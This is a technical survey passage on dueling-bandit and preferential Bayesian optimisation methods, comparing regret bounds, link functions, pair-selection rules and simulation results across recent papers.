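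Kim and colleagues' better rate for finite lists matters mainly when options have many features. With 20 options and four features, as in the simulations, it lowers the leading factor only from 4 to about 3.5. Their method doesn't use kernels, so it doesn't replace the 2021 algorithm for functions like the camelback.

Other researchers have kept the dueling kernel but changed how the algorithm fits the data. Squared error suits duels that produce a number, but it also treats a binary choice as a number. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) instead estimates f with a logistic loss, which models the probability that one option wins.

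## What changes when the evaluator says only which option is better?

When a detector or a judge scores two options, the learner can subtract the scores to get a noisy estimate of the difference in utility. A person who tastes two cakes and picks the better one tells the learner only which cake won, so there are no scores to subtract. Kirschner and Krause write that their model of a duel includes such binary answers, but this is true only under one special link function.

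### A win is not a noisy difference

The bias-robust model requires the outcome of a duel to equal the difference in utility, f(x₁) − f(x₂), on average. If the learner records +1 when x₁ wins and −1 when it loses, the average outcome is 2P(x₁ beats x₂) − 1. This equals the difference in utility only under the linear link that Doubler and MultiSBM assume, where P(x₁ beats x₂) is (1 + f(x₁) − f(x₂))/2. Binary answers do meet the model's other requirement, a limit on how often large errors occur, because their errors are bounded.

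Under the logistic link, the average outcomes for A against B and B against C don't sum to the average for A against C. If the options have utilities 2, 1 and 0, the averages are 0.46 for A against B, 0.46 for B against C, and 0.76 for A against C. If these were differences in utility, the last would be 0.92. Multiplying all three by a nonzero constant doesn't fix this, because the third still wouldn't equal the sum of the first two.

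A learner that ignores this can pick the wrong winner. Suppose A, B, C and D have utilities 4, 3.5, 1.75 and 0, and the learner has duelled A against D, B against C, and C against D many times each. A averages 0.96 against D, B averages 0.70 against C, and C averages 0.70 against D. A least-squares fit therefore puts A 0.96 ahead of D and B 1.41 ahead of D, which ranks B above A by 0.44, although A is better by 0.5. More duels between the same pairs only make the learner more certain of the wrong order, but enough direct duels between A and B would correct it.

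The noise also varies from duel to duel. The variance of an outcome coded as +1 or −1 is 1 when the two options tie, but only 0.07 when one leads by 4. Kirschner and Krause acknowledge that their method does not use this variation.

Pásztor and colleagues make a related objection to earlier kernel methods, including Kirschner and Krause's. These methods use regression for a classification problem, so their predicted probabilities can fall below 0 or above 1. Pásztor and colleagues consider the approach valid but wasteful of samples. To test this, they gave several learners yes-or-no rewards for single options and had all of them choose options by upper confidence bounds. On the Ackley function, a standard benchmark with many local peaks, the learner with a classification model had the lowest regret over 2,000 rounds. GP-UCB, which uses regression, had the next lowest, and most of the gap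 between the two arose in the early rounds.

The objection applies only to evaluators who choose, not to those who give scores.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

The replacement for squared error is the logistic loss. For each past duel, take the probability that a candidate function f gives to the answer the evaluator actually gave. The fitted function is the one that minimises

Σ −ln(probability of the observed answer) + (λ/2)‖f‖².

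Suppose f scores one option 4 units above another, which corresponds to a 0.98 probability that it wins. The logistic loss therefore adds only 0.02 if that option wins, but 4.02 if it loses. Squared error, with a win coded as 1, adds (4 − 1)² = 9 when the option wins, so it penalises f even though f predicted the win correctly.

If the cake with 300 grams of sugar in the earlier example wins a single binary duel against the cake with 360 grams, again with λ = 1, the fitted utilities are +0.33 and −0.33. This gives the winner a 66% chance of winning again. After ten straight wins, the fitted difference is 2.12 and the chance is 89%. These numbers have no closed formula, but the fitting problem has a single minimum and one unknown coefficient per duel, so gradient descent can find the solution.

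The dueling kernel stays the same. Pásztor and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the kernel, the function h(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′) has the same norm under the dueling kernel as f has under the original one. They can therefore treat a duel as a yes-or-no reward for a pair and apply the confidence bounds they proved for such rewards.

### The price of one-sided duels

The confidence bounds contain a constant, κ (kappa), that the quantitative case doesn't have. It is the largest value of one over the slope of the link function, taken over all pairs of options. The slope of the logistic link is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning, so one over the slope is 4 when two options have equal utility. If utilities range from −5 to 5, the two utilities in the most one-sided duel differ by 10, and κ is 22,028.

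The weaker option wins such a duel about once in 22,000 attempts. A learner can tell a difference of 10 from a difference of 9 only by observing how often these upsets occur, so nearly every duel between the two options adds very little information about the size of the difference.

But the bounds treat every duel as if it were this uninformative. The formula for the uncertainty of a difference is the same as before, with λκ in place of λ. With λ = 1, halving the variance for the two cakes takes about 2 duels if κ is 4, and about 11,000 if κ is 22,028. The multiplier that turns this uncertainty into a margin of error also grows with √κ.

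The problem arose before kernels were used, in linear dueling bandits, where the utility is a weighted sum of d features. The learner runs a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. Saha's 2021 algorithm MaxInP keeps a set of plausible winners and duels the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. According to *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, MaxInP and two later linear methods have regret of order κd√T. Because weighted sums are restrictive, the next step was to combine the logistic loss with a kernel.

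### Three rules for picking a pair

To see how the kernel algorithms differ, suppose A leads B by an estimated 0.2 and C by an estimated 1.0. The margins of error are 0.5 for the difference between A and B, 1.1 for A and C, and 1.15 for B and C, so any of the three could still be the best.

*Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces **POP-BO**. The algorithm keeps every function of bounded norm that fits the past answers almost as well as the best-fitting one. Each duel compares the newest option from the previous round with the option that could beat it by the most under any of the functions kept.

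If the previous option is C, A could lead C by 2.1 and B could lead C by 1.95, so A is the challenger. In the next round, A is the reference. If the estimates haven't changed, B could lead A by 0.3 and C could lead A by 0.1, so B is the next challenger.

Each duel therefore needs only one new option. Xu and colleagues give the example of room temperature, which people can judge only after sitting in the room. Someone who remembers the last setting needs to try only the new one, which halves the work but makes the answer depend on memory.

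The regret is of order (γ_T·T)^(3/4), where γ_T is the maximum information gain after T duels. Xu and colleagues describe this as the first bound on total regret for preferential Bayesian optimisation. Kirschner and Krause's earlier bound covers quantitative duels.

**MaxMinLCB**, by Pásztor and colleagues, chooses both options through a game between a leader and a follower. For each possible leader, the follower is the opponent that gives the leader the lowest lower confidence bound on its performance. The algorithm picks the leader whose lowest bound is highest.

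In the example, A's worst opponent is B, because A could trail B by as much as 0.3 but C by only 0.1. B could trail A by as much as 0.7, and C could trail A by as much as 2.1. A has the smallest worst-case deficit, so it becomes the leader and duels B, the follower. The algorithm uses bounds on the probability of winning instead of the utility difference, but the choice here is the same. Choosing the leader this way keeps regret low, and the duel tests whether the leader is the best option. As the margins shrink, the leader and follower both converge to the best option.

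The regret bound is of order κ²·Γ·√T and holds for all T simultaneously, so the number of duels doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Finding the best leader means solving one optimisation problem inside another, which is slow in large spaces unless the algorithm approximates the solution.

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) introduces **MR-LPF** (Multi-Round Learning from Preference-based Feedback), which divides the T duels into a few rounds of many duels each. Within a round, it always duels the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain, here B and C, even though A looks better than both. At the end of the round, it fits the utilities to that round's answers and drops every option that some other option almost certainly beats.

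A total of 10,000 duels is split into rounds of 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112. Early rounds are short because they include poor options. The algorithm needs the total in advance, and each new fit excludes the answers from earlier rounds. Kayal and colleagues give its regret as √(Γ·T), up to logarithmic factors and without κ.

These rates differ most for rough functions. The table shows how each bound grows for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, omitting κ and logarithmic factors.

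| Algorithm | Regret bound | 2 dimensions | 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | (Γ·T)^(3/4) | T^0.96 | T^1.16 |
| MaxMinLCB | κ²·Γ·√T | T^0.79 | T^1.05 |
| MR-LPF | √(Γ·T) | T^0.64 | T^0.77 |

In six dimensions, only MR-LPF has a useful guarantee, because the other two exponents are above 1. A bound of the form √(Γ·T) grows more slowly than T for every Matérn kernel, because Γ does.

### Why it helps to fix the duels before seeing the answers

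MR-LPF gains a factor of √Γ over MaxMinLCB because the answers within a round don't affect which pairs it duels in that round. The uncertainty of a difference depends on which pairs the learner has compared, not on which option won, so the learner could give the evaluator the whole list of duels at the start of the round.

If A and B are equally good, a learner that always runs two duels finds that A wins half of them on average. A second learner stops if A loses the first duel and otherwise runs another. A's share of wins is then 0 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.25, and 1 with probability 0.25, so it averages 0.375. The second learner underrates A on average because it stops collecting data after a loss.

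An algorithm that uses each answer to choose later duels has a milder form of this problem. Its confidence bounds must hold no matter how the answers affect those duels, which adds Γ to the expression under the square root in the margin of error. If the duels are fixed in advance, an ordinary bound for sums of independent errors, without Γ, should be enough.

The published proof has a gap here. It writes the error of the fitted difference as a weighted sum of the errors in the individual answers, then applies a bound that requires the weights to be independent of those errors. The weights would be independent with squared error, but with the logistic loss they also depend on the slope of the link between the true and the fitted differences, and the fitted differences depend on the answers. Fixing the duels removes one source of dependence, but the proof doesn't deal with the dependence through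 the slope. The result may still hold, perhaps with an extra condition, but proving it requires a further argument.

### Do choices teach as much as scores?

Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of binary duels needed to find a nearly optimal option is of the same order as the number of numerical scores needed. This is surprising because a choice between two options seems to carry much less information than a score.

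When two options are close, reporting only which is better loses little information. Suppose an evaluator perceives the difference between two options with standard logistic noise, and reports either that difference as a number or only which option seems better. When the options are tied, the choice contains three quarters as much statistical information about the true difference as the number does. When one option leads by 5, the choice contains only 2% as much. This partly explains why an algorithm that soon restricts itself to close duels learns almost as fast from choices as from numbers.

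For a Matérn kernel, MR-LPF provably needs at most on the order of 1/ε^(2 + d/ν) duels to find an option that loses to the best one with probability no more than ½ + ε. Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that no algorithm can beat this rate with numerical scores.

The two results assume different noise, though. The lower bound is for scores with normally distributed noise, while binary duels under the logistic link correspond to comparing two scores with Gumbel noise, which is skewed. The two scores determine the winner, so T duels can't be more useful than 2T such scores. Kayal and colleagues say this comparison is an informal justification and not a proof that their bound is optimal. It also concerns only rates of growth, so choices could still need several times as many samples as scores.

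κ does not disappear entirely. In the first round, MR-LPF may duel any two options, and its margins of error contain the full κ. Once these margins are small enough, every remaining option beats every other with a probability between ¼ and ¾. One over the slope is then at most 16/3, so the algorithm can use 6 in place of κ from the second round on.

This only works if the first round is long enough, so the theorem applies only when T exceeds a minimum, T₀. According to its formula, T₀ grows roughly with the fourth power of κ. In one of the paper's own tests, utility differences lie between −3 and 3, so κ is only 22, and λ = 0.05. With these values, 100 options and an error probability of 0.05, T₀ is more than 100 billion duels, compared with the 2,000 in the test.

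κ also affects the regret of the second round, because the first round's margins determine how bad the surviving options can be. The final formula in the paper applies the smaller margins of the last round throughout and so omits this effect. Following the printed steps with the correct margins gives the second round a regret of order κ·√(Γ·T). This is easy to repair, by making the second round as short as the first. Its regret is then at most of order √T, and every later round starts from margins without κ.

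The theory therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline. If the gap in the confidence bound can be closed, learning improves as fast with binary duels as with scores over a very long run. The bounds can't show whether 200 choices are as useful as 200 scores.

### Two analyses from 2026

Unlike MR-LPF, the algorithm in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simplicity of choosing one duel at a time. It fits the utilities with the logistic loss and treats the result as a Gaussian process. In each round it draws two independent random functions from this process and pits the option that maximises one against the option that maximises the other.

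This works because a random draw of the function on pairs is still a difference, f(x) − f(x′). The same x maximises it whatever x′ is, so the algorithm can choose each option without considering the other. This isn't true of an upper confidence bound on a difference, because the margin of error depends on both options.

If the margins in the example are two standard deviations, A comes out best in about 76% of draws. The algorithm then compares A with itself in about 58% of rounds, and compares two different options in most of the others. Lazzaro and colleagues spread the draws more widely to avoid exploring too little, which lowers both percentages.

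The same rule chooses both options in a comparison, so neither is treated as the current best that the other must beat. Lazzaro and colleagues consider this symmetry desirable, and sometimes necessary, when the evaluator is a person or a language model.

The proven regret bound is of order Γ·√T, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known bound for Thompson sampling with numerical scores. It also matches the rate for MaxMinLCB, but is larger than the one given for MR-LPF by a factor of √Γ. The margins of error still depend on κ, through both the multiplier and the uncertainty itself.

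*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* deals with κ without using rounds. Its algorithm, GINOP, picks both options together, as the pair that maximises

estimated utility of x + estimated utility of x′ + width of the confidence interval for their difference.

If we set A's estimated utility to 0 in the example, the pair A and C scores 0 − 1.0 + 2.2 = 1.2, where 2.2 is the width, or twice the margin of error. B and C score 1.1, and A and B score 0.8. GINOP therefore duels A against C, which is neither the most uncertain pair nor the pair with the highest estimated utilities. A duel between an option and itself has zero width, so the algorithm chooses one only when it has little left to learn.

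This rule guarantees that the regret of a round, measured in utility, is at most the width of the interval for the pair shown. The proof then uses the fact that a one-sided duel always includes a poor option, which adds a lot of regret. An algorithm with low regret therefore runs few such duels, and most of its duels are close to a tie, where one over the slope is 4. The algorithm benefits because it weights each past duel by the estimated slope at that duel, instead of assuming the worst case for all of them.

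When the utility is a weighted sum of d features, the regret is of order d√T + κd³. The main term, d√T, does not depend on κ and matches the lower bound for linear dueling bandits. The paper concludes that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from direct rewards. But with ten features and κ = 22,028, the κ term is larger until about five trillion duels, ignoring constants.

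For kernels, the paper's general formula gives about Γ·√T + κ·Γ³. Under the squared-exponential kernel, Γ grows so slowly that the κ term becomes minor. But for the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in two dimensions, Γ³ grows like T^0.86 and Γ·√T like T^0.79, so the κ term eventually dominates.

GINOP's theory also covers utility functions that are neither weighted sums nor smooth under a known kernel, including neural networks. For neural dueling bandits with very wide networks, Verma and colleagues (2025) had proved a regret bound of order κ·d̃·√T, where d̃ is an effective number of dimensions. GINOP removes κ from the main term, but nobody has yet found an efficient way to compute its choices for general classes of functions.

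### What the simulations found

Pásztor and colleagues compared MaxMinLCB with information-directed sampling, the rule Kirschner and Krause's 2021 algorithm uses to choose pairs. They used their own logistic confidence bounds for every method, so the comparison tests the rules for choosing pairs, not the 2021 algorithm as published. The table shows the dueling regret after 2,000 duels, averaged over 20 runs, with standard errors.

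| Test | MaxMinLCB | MultiSBM | Information-directed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 104 ± 13 | 89 ± 13 | 163 ± 22 |
| Matyas | 125 ± 5 | 106 ± 7 | 128 ± 5 |
| Rosenbrock | 27 ± 4 | 25 ± 5 | 58 ± 13 |
| Ackley | 56 ± 2 | 65 ± 0.5 | 111 ± 9 |
| Eggholder | 113 ± 6 | 134 ± 3 | 141 ± 12 |
| Hölder | 141 ± 26 | 136 ± 15 | 132 ± 15 |
| Michalewicz | 138 ± 14 | 155 ± 10 | 188 ± 21 |
| Yelp restaurants | 175 ± 22 | 199 ± 25 | 255 ± 22 |

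MaxMinLCB had lower regret than information-directed sampling in seven of the eight tests, though the difference on Matyas is within the error. Pásztor and colleagues write that information-directed sampling did best on Matyas, but MultiSBM did better in their table.

MultiSBM had lower average regret than MaxMinLCB in four tests and higher in the other four. This version of MultiSBM chooses the same duels as POP-BO when both use the same confidence bounds. POP-BO's weak guarantee is therefore poor evidence about its selection rule, which is competitive when the confidence bounds are tighter.

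The Yelp test uses 275 restaurants in Philadelphia and 20 users who had reviewed many of them. A language model turned the text of each restaurant's reviews into a list of 32 numbers, and the kernel measured similarity between these lists. A user's star ratings served as the utilities. The data contain 2,563 reviews for 5,500 possible combinations of user and restaurant, so the researchers estimated the missing ratings, more than half of the total, from those of similar users.

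The test used a computer to draw each answer from the logistic link, the same model the algorithms assume, instead of asking people to compare two restaurants. It shows that a kernel can work on descriptions derived from text, but not that diners choose according to that model. It also allows 2,000 duels per user, far more than anyone would answer.

Kayal and colleagues repeated the Yelp test with their own code and averaged the results over 60 runs. They compared MR-LPF only with MaxMinLCB, and MR-LPF had lower regret on the Yelp test, the Ackley function and three random functions. Its regret stayed roughly level within each round and dropped sharply when the round ended and the method removed the poor options.

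On the Yelp data, they tuned the multiplier for the margins of error separately for each algorithm, choosing 0.1 for MR-LPF and 2 for MaxMinLCB. They set it to 1 for the other tests. For the Ackley function, the theorem requires a multiplier of at least 8 in every round, even with only 100 options. As in Kirschner and Krause's simulations, the version that performed well explores less than the version with the guarantee.

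In a test on the Ackley function with 30 options, 2,000 duels and 20 runs, GINOP had lower regret than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, while MR-LPF came close to GINOP. The paper attributes these results to κ, which affects every method in the comparison except GINOP and MR-LPF. GINOP also beat three linear methods on a problem with ten features, and two neural methods on a cosine-shaped utility.

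## How do Bayesian optimisers used in practice choose the next pair?

The regret bounds in the previous section depend on a kernel and a limit on the size of f, both of which people tuning a recipe or a robot usually have to guess. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) points out that POP-BO even needs direct measurements of f to set some of its parameters. Practitioners mostly use preferential Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the kernel's settings from the answers and picks each pair by a rule that has done well in tests, often without a regret bound.

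### The Gaussian-process preference model

Most of these optimisers build on the model in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005). It treats f as a draw from a Gaussian process and uses the probit link, with utility differences divided by σ, the size of the evaluator's random error in judging a single option. The values of σ and the kernel's width are chosen to maximise the probability of the observed answers. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of different options, not the number of duels, so repeating duels between the same options adds little time.

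Predictions allow for both the evaluator's error and the model's uncertainty. If σ = 1 and one option's lead over another is known to be exactly 1, it wins with probability 0.76. If the lead is instead estimated at 1 with a variance of 2, the predicted probability is 0.69.

Answers to duels leave the learner with a distribution over f that isn't normal, as it would be after scores with normal noise. Suppose the first option's utility minus the second's starts with a normal distribution centred on 0. If the evaluator never errs, a win for the first option rules out every negative difference and leaves only the right half of the bell curve. If the evaluator makes random errors, negative differences become less likely but remain possible. The distribution is still lopsided, and it has no simple formula for many duels at once.

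Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact distribution with a bell curve centred on its peak, with the same curvature there. After one win with σ = 1, the approximation gives a mean difference of 0.72, compared with the exact value of 0.80. With σ = 0.1, it gives a mean of 0.34 instead of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.55 instead of 0.86. The approximation can therefore be poor for a very consistent evaluator. Many newer programs instead use variational inference, which looks for the bell curve that best fits the whole distribution.

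Skew Gaussian processes avoid the approximation by representing the lopsided distribution exactly. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) explains that nobody can sample from this distribution directly, but sampling from a normal distribution cut off by linear constraints gives the same result. This takes time, and in tests by Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, a method based on skew Gaussian processes was slower than qEUBO, a popular method with a Gaussian approximation. It took 716 seconds on a problem with 16 settings and 7,550 seconds on one with 32, while qEUBO took 171 and 707 seconds.

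Benavoli and Azzimonti bring these models together in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), along with models for evaluators who cannot tell similar options apart or who have several conflicting aims.

### Choosing pairs by random draws

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) fits a Gaussian process to pairs instead of single options, so the model predicts the probability that x beats x′. It rates each option by a continuous version of the Borda score, called the soft-Copeland score. If a hidden utility exists, the best option has the highest score.

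In dueling Thompson sampling, their main rule, the learner first draws a random preference function from the model and picks the option with the highest score under that draw. It then picks the opponent for which the win probability is most uncertain.

That uncertainty is different from uncertainty about which option will win. After a thousand duels between two equally good options, each is still equally likely to win the next one, but the learner has a precise estimate of that probability. A rule that chose the duel with the least predictable result would keep repeating this one. González and colleagues also tried a version of expected improvement, a standard rule that picks the option with the largest expected gain over the current best. It was slow to compute and tended to explore too little.

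In the earlier example with three options, A leads B by an estimated 0.2 and C by 1.0, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.55 respectively. Under the logistic link, A's win probability is uncertain by about 0.06 against B and 0.11 against C. If the first step picks A, the second step picks C because that comparison is more uncertain, even though B is more likely than C to be better than A.

González and colleagues report that their approach needs far fewer duels than methods that ignore similarities between options. But computing the score requires averaging over the whole design space. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (*qEUBO*, 2023) consider this intractable even for problems with a moderate number of settings.

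*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) introduces a simpler method, KernelSelfSparring. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate each individual option's probability of beating the best option. For each side of the duel, the learner draws a separate random function from the model and shows the option that maximises it. The winner then gets a score of 1 and the loser 0.

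These scores don't account for the opponent's strength, so an early win over a bad option counts as much as a later win over a good one. The method relies on the opponents improving until nearly all of them are close to the best. For a finite list of unrelated options, Sui and colleagues proved that regret eventually grows at the K log T rate, but they only conjectured a guarantee for the kernel version. In simulations on a one-dimensional function with 30 inputs, KernelSelfSparring had much lower regret over 100 duels than the method of González and colleagues. The same rule can also be used to choose more than two options to show at a time.

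### The expected value of the better option

qEUBO stands for "expected utility of the best option", with q for the number of options shown. For duels, the learner picks the pair that maximises the expected value of max(f(x₁), f(x₂)). If the first option has estimated utility μ₁ and leads by m, and the difference has standard deviation r, this value is

μ₁ + r·φ(m/r) − m·Φ(−m/r),

where φ is the standard normal density.

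Suppose the favourite has an estimated utility of 1 and there are two possible rivals. The first has an estimated utility of 0.5, and its difference from the favourite has a standard deviation of 1. The second has an estimated utility of 0.9, and its difference from the favourite has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each rival has a 31% chance of being better than the favourite, but the first could be better by much more. The expected utility of the better option in the pair is about 1.20 with the first rival and 1.04 with the second, so the learner chooses the first.

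qEUBO doesn't always choose the more uncertain option. In the example with A, B and C, a duel between A and B has an expected value 0.030 above A's estimate, compared with 0.008 for a duel between A and C. qEUBO therefore picks B as the rival, whereas dueling Thompson sampling picks C.

Astudillo and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal if the evaluator never errs and only one question remains. After the answer, the learner can recommend the winner, whose value is on average the expected maximum. No other question can do better. For any question, the learner would recommend one option after each of the two possible answers, and asking the evaluator to compare those two options directly would do at least as well.

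With logistic noise of scale λ, the value of the chosen question is at most 0.28λ below that of the best noise-free question. This guarantee can be too weak to be useful. In the example with λ = 1, the lower bound on the final value is 1.20 − 0.28 = 0.92, but the learner can get 1 by recommending the favourite without asking anything.

Earlier work borrowed qEI, a version of expected improvement for several options at once, from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Once the value of the current best option is well known, qEI avoids showing it because measuring it again would bring no improvement, but in a duel the current best is often the most useful opponent. Astudillo and colleagues construct a case where qEI never finds the best option. They also show that, for a finite list of options and under some technical conditions, qEUBO's expected shortfall after n questions tends to zero faster than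 1/n.

qEUBO was tested on six problems with four to seven settings each, including the design of a car cab and preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. After some random initial questions, a simulated evaluator answered 150 more chosen by each method. With two options per question, qEUBO had the lowest final shortfall on five of the six problems. It took 7 to 12 seconds to choose a pair, compared with 13 to 25 for a method that measures information about the location of the best option. Showing four options at a time instead of two reduced the number of questions needed, and going from four to six helped less.

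### Looking one answer ahead

qEUBO assumes that the next answer will be correct. The knowledge gradient drops this assumption and asks how much the best estimate is expected to rise after one more answer, which may be wrong. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, this is hard to compute because the next score can be any number. A duel has only two outcomes, and Wu and Gardner found an exact formula for the estimates after each one. If x₁ beats x₂, the new estimate at any option x is

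μ(x) + [φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] · c(x) / √(r² + 1), with τ = m/√(r² + 1).

Here c(x) is the covariance between f(x) and the difference f(x₁) − f(x₂). The noise level is set so that an option 1 unit better wins 84% of duels.

This changes the value of the two pairs above. If the favourite loses to the uncertain rival, it falls behind by 0.23, so the learner switches its recommendation. The expected final value is 1.08, lower than qEUBO's 1.20 but still a gain. If the favourite loses to the other rival, it still leads by 0.07. If these two are the only candidates, neither answer would change the recommendation, so the duel has no immediate value, although its qEUBO value is 1.04.

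Wu and Gardner compared the rules on six standard functions with two to seven inputs, over 100 duels and 20 runs. They set the noise so that 10% of answers were wrong in duels between options from the top 1% of the space. The knowledge gradient had the smallest final shortfall on five of the six functions. It also beat nearly all the other methods when 30% of such answers were wrong. An improved version of expected improvement, which does not account for duels, was also competitive, so qEI's failure in theory does not necessarily appear within 100 duels.

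The knowledge gradient did slightly worse than EUBO, the pair version of qEUBO, on the two-dimensional Levy function with an evaluator who never erred. After 50 duels, its shortfall was 0.0191, compared with 0.0182 for EUBO. Because its formula assumed noisy answers, it avoided duels between similar options and compared points on either side of the estimated peak. EUBO compared points close to the peak, which worked better with perfect answers. The difference in this one example is tiny, but the knowledge gradient depends on a realistic noise level in other problems too. Its formula is also exact only for the next answer, because it starts from a Gaussian approximation of all the previous ones.

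### Many settings at once

All these rules search the whole design space, which becomes impractical with dozens of settings. Menn, Kober and colleagues adapted three local methods to duels. TuRPBO searches a box around the current best option. The box grows after several new options in a row beat the current best and shrinks after several failures. GIPBO uses duels near the current point to estimate which direction leads to better options, then takes a step of fixed length in that direction. PrefSQP also estimates the curvature and uses it to decide how far to move.

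The tests used random functions with 8 to 96 inputs. The local methods did best when the functions had many inputs and changed quickly, and TuRPBO was the most reliable overall. On smooth functions, methods that searched the whole space often did better, because a local method that started from two random points could get stuck on a minor peak.

On two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 settings, TuRPBO found the best final designs when it started from the best of many random trials. Without such a start, the purely local methods were less reliable. After the random trials, the runs used ten more per setting, or 1,020 for the larger robot, which is probably more questions than a person would answer.

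### Reusing the last trial

POP-BO compares each new option with the previous one, so it doesn't have to make a second new option for each duel. If making an option uses as much of the budget as judging a pair, 100 units cover about 50 such duels, but only 33 between two new options. Erarslan and colleagues found that reusing the last option worked better than making two new ones in this case. When judging used most of the budget, two new options were slightly better, and when making options used most of it, comparing each new option with several old ones was best.

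Their method always compares the new option with the last, which suits food that has to be judged warm. The evaluator can also answer "no difference". The model assumes that evaluators give this answer whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold, which is estimated from their answers. The method then picks the option whose comparison with the last is expected to reveal most about the highest value of f. This favours options that differ from the last by about the threshold, because obvious and imperceptible differences both reveal little.

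The table shows the shortfall of the recommended option after 30 rounds, averaged over 30 runs. All methods had to reuse the last option. The second column gives the share of random pairs that the simulated evaluator could not tell apart.

| Function | "No difference" | EUBO | New method, threshold fixed at zero | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Six-hump camel | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
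| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Levy | 17% | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Bukin | 10% | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Cross-in-tray | 20% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.150 |
| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

Without the threshold, the new method was no better than EUBO on six of the seven functions, so most of the benefit comes from the third answer. EUBO did better when the evaluator could always tell the options apart, but the new method outperformed it once about 10% of random pairs were indistinguishable. The simulated evaluator followed the same threshold model that the new method assumes, which favours that method.

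### Trials that crash

Some trials fail outright, such as when a drone hits the floor. Ordinary preferential optimisation records only that the trial lost a duel, so it may soon try something similar. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents CrashPBO, which lets the user report a crash and records it as a loss against every successful trial. With ten successes and five crashes, the method adds 50 artificial duels to the data. The user can also report a very bad trial as a crash, even if it didn't fail outright.

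They simulated problems where about half of all settings led to a crash.

| Each new trial is compared with | Crashes per trial, EUBO | Crashes per trial, CrashPBO | Performance, EUBO | Performance, CrashPBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best so far | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The last trial | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Another new trial | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The 63% reduction in crashes that the paper highlights comes from the first row. Someone who already compares two new trials would see a reduction of only a third. Performance differed little between the rows, given standard deviations above 0.1. Comparing with the last trial performed worst, but it may be the only option when food cools quickly.

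### A guaranteed minimum quality

A learner that experiments on customers may have to stay close to the quality those customers already get. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) scores each option by its probability of beating the best available option, so the maximum score is 0.5. At every point, the scores of the better option in each duel so far must add up to at least 1 − α times the total for a trusted baseline.

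Their algorithm for utilities that are weighted sums of features keeps a safety budget, which starts at zero. Like MaxInP, it proposes the most uncertain pair of plausible winners, but it also computes an upper bound c on the pair's regret. The better option in the pair scores at least ½ − c/4. Suppose the baseline scores 0.4 and α is 0.05, so each round requires 0.38. A pair with c = 1 could score as low as 0.25, which would use up 0.13 of the budget. If the budget is too small, the algorithm shows the baseline with an informative partner instead, which adds 0.02 to the budget. Seven such rounds add enough for one risky pair, and the learner gains information from each round.

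In simulations with 50 options per round and α = 0.05, MaxInP fell to 83.9% of the baseline's total score and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99.1%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of MaxInP. Always showing the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of the conservative version.

The guarantee covers only the running total, not each round, and one of the two options can be terrible as long as the other is good. The learner also needs to know the baseline's score, or at least limits on it. In the simulations, Deb and colleagues shrank the confidence margins to 5% of their theoretical size, so the theory does not guarantee the safety they observed.

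### Choosing the final design and stopping

The usual recommendation is the option with the highest estimated utility, not the winner of the last duel or the option with the most wins. An option can win often because it met weak opponents, and the model corrects for this. The recommended option may never have been tried, though, so it makes sense to produce it and compare it with the current design in new duels. The smaller the improvement, the more duels this check needs.

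The tests described here all ran for a fixed number of rounds, so they give little evidence about when to stop. One rule, based on the knowledge gradient, is to stop when the expected gain from the next duel is too small to justify running it. But this can end the search too early. In the example where the favourite leads its rival by 0.1, no single answer can change the recommendation, but about four straight losses would. A more cautious rule is to stop when the favourite's largest plausible regret, which Kirschner and Krause's algorithm computes in every round, is too small to matter.

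Both rules rely on the model being accurate. Erarslan and colleagues warn that a shrinking gap between the options tried and the model's optimum does not prove that the search has found the true optimum. A useful report therefore gives the recommended design's estimated lead over the current design, with its uncertainty, and the results of any new duels. It should also list other designs that the evaluator probably couldn't distinguish from the recommended one, since the cheapest of them may be the best choice.

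### What a biased evaluator would do to these methods

None of these methods corrects for bias, because they all treat the answers as the result of utility differences and random error. Kirschner and Krause's cancellation needs scores, so it doesn't help here. If an evaluator favours sweeter cakes for reasons unrelated to the real goal, every method will move towards sweeter cakes.

A preference for whichever option comes last affects the methods differently. Rules that pick two new options, such as qEUBO and the knowledge gradient, let the user randomise the order. Suppose one option is better by 0.5 and the later option gets a bonus of 1. Under the logistic link, the better option wins 82% of duels when it comes last and 38% when it comes first. Randomising the order brings its average to 60%, close to the 62% it would win without the bias.

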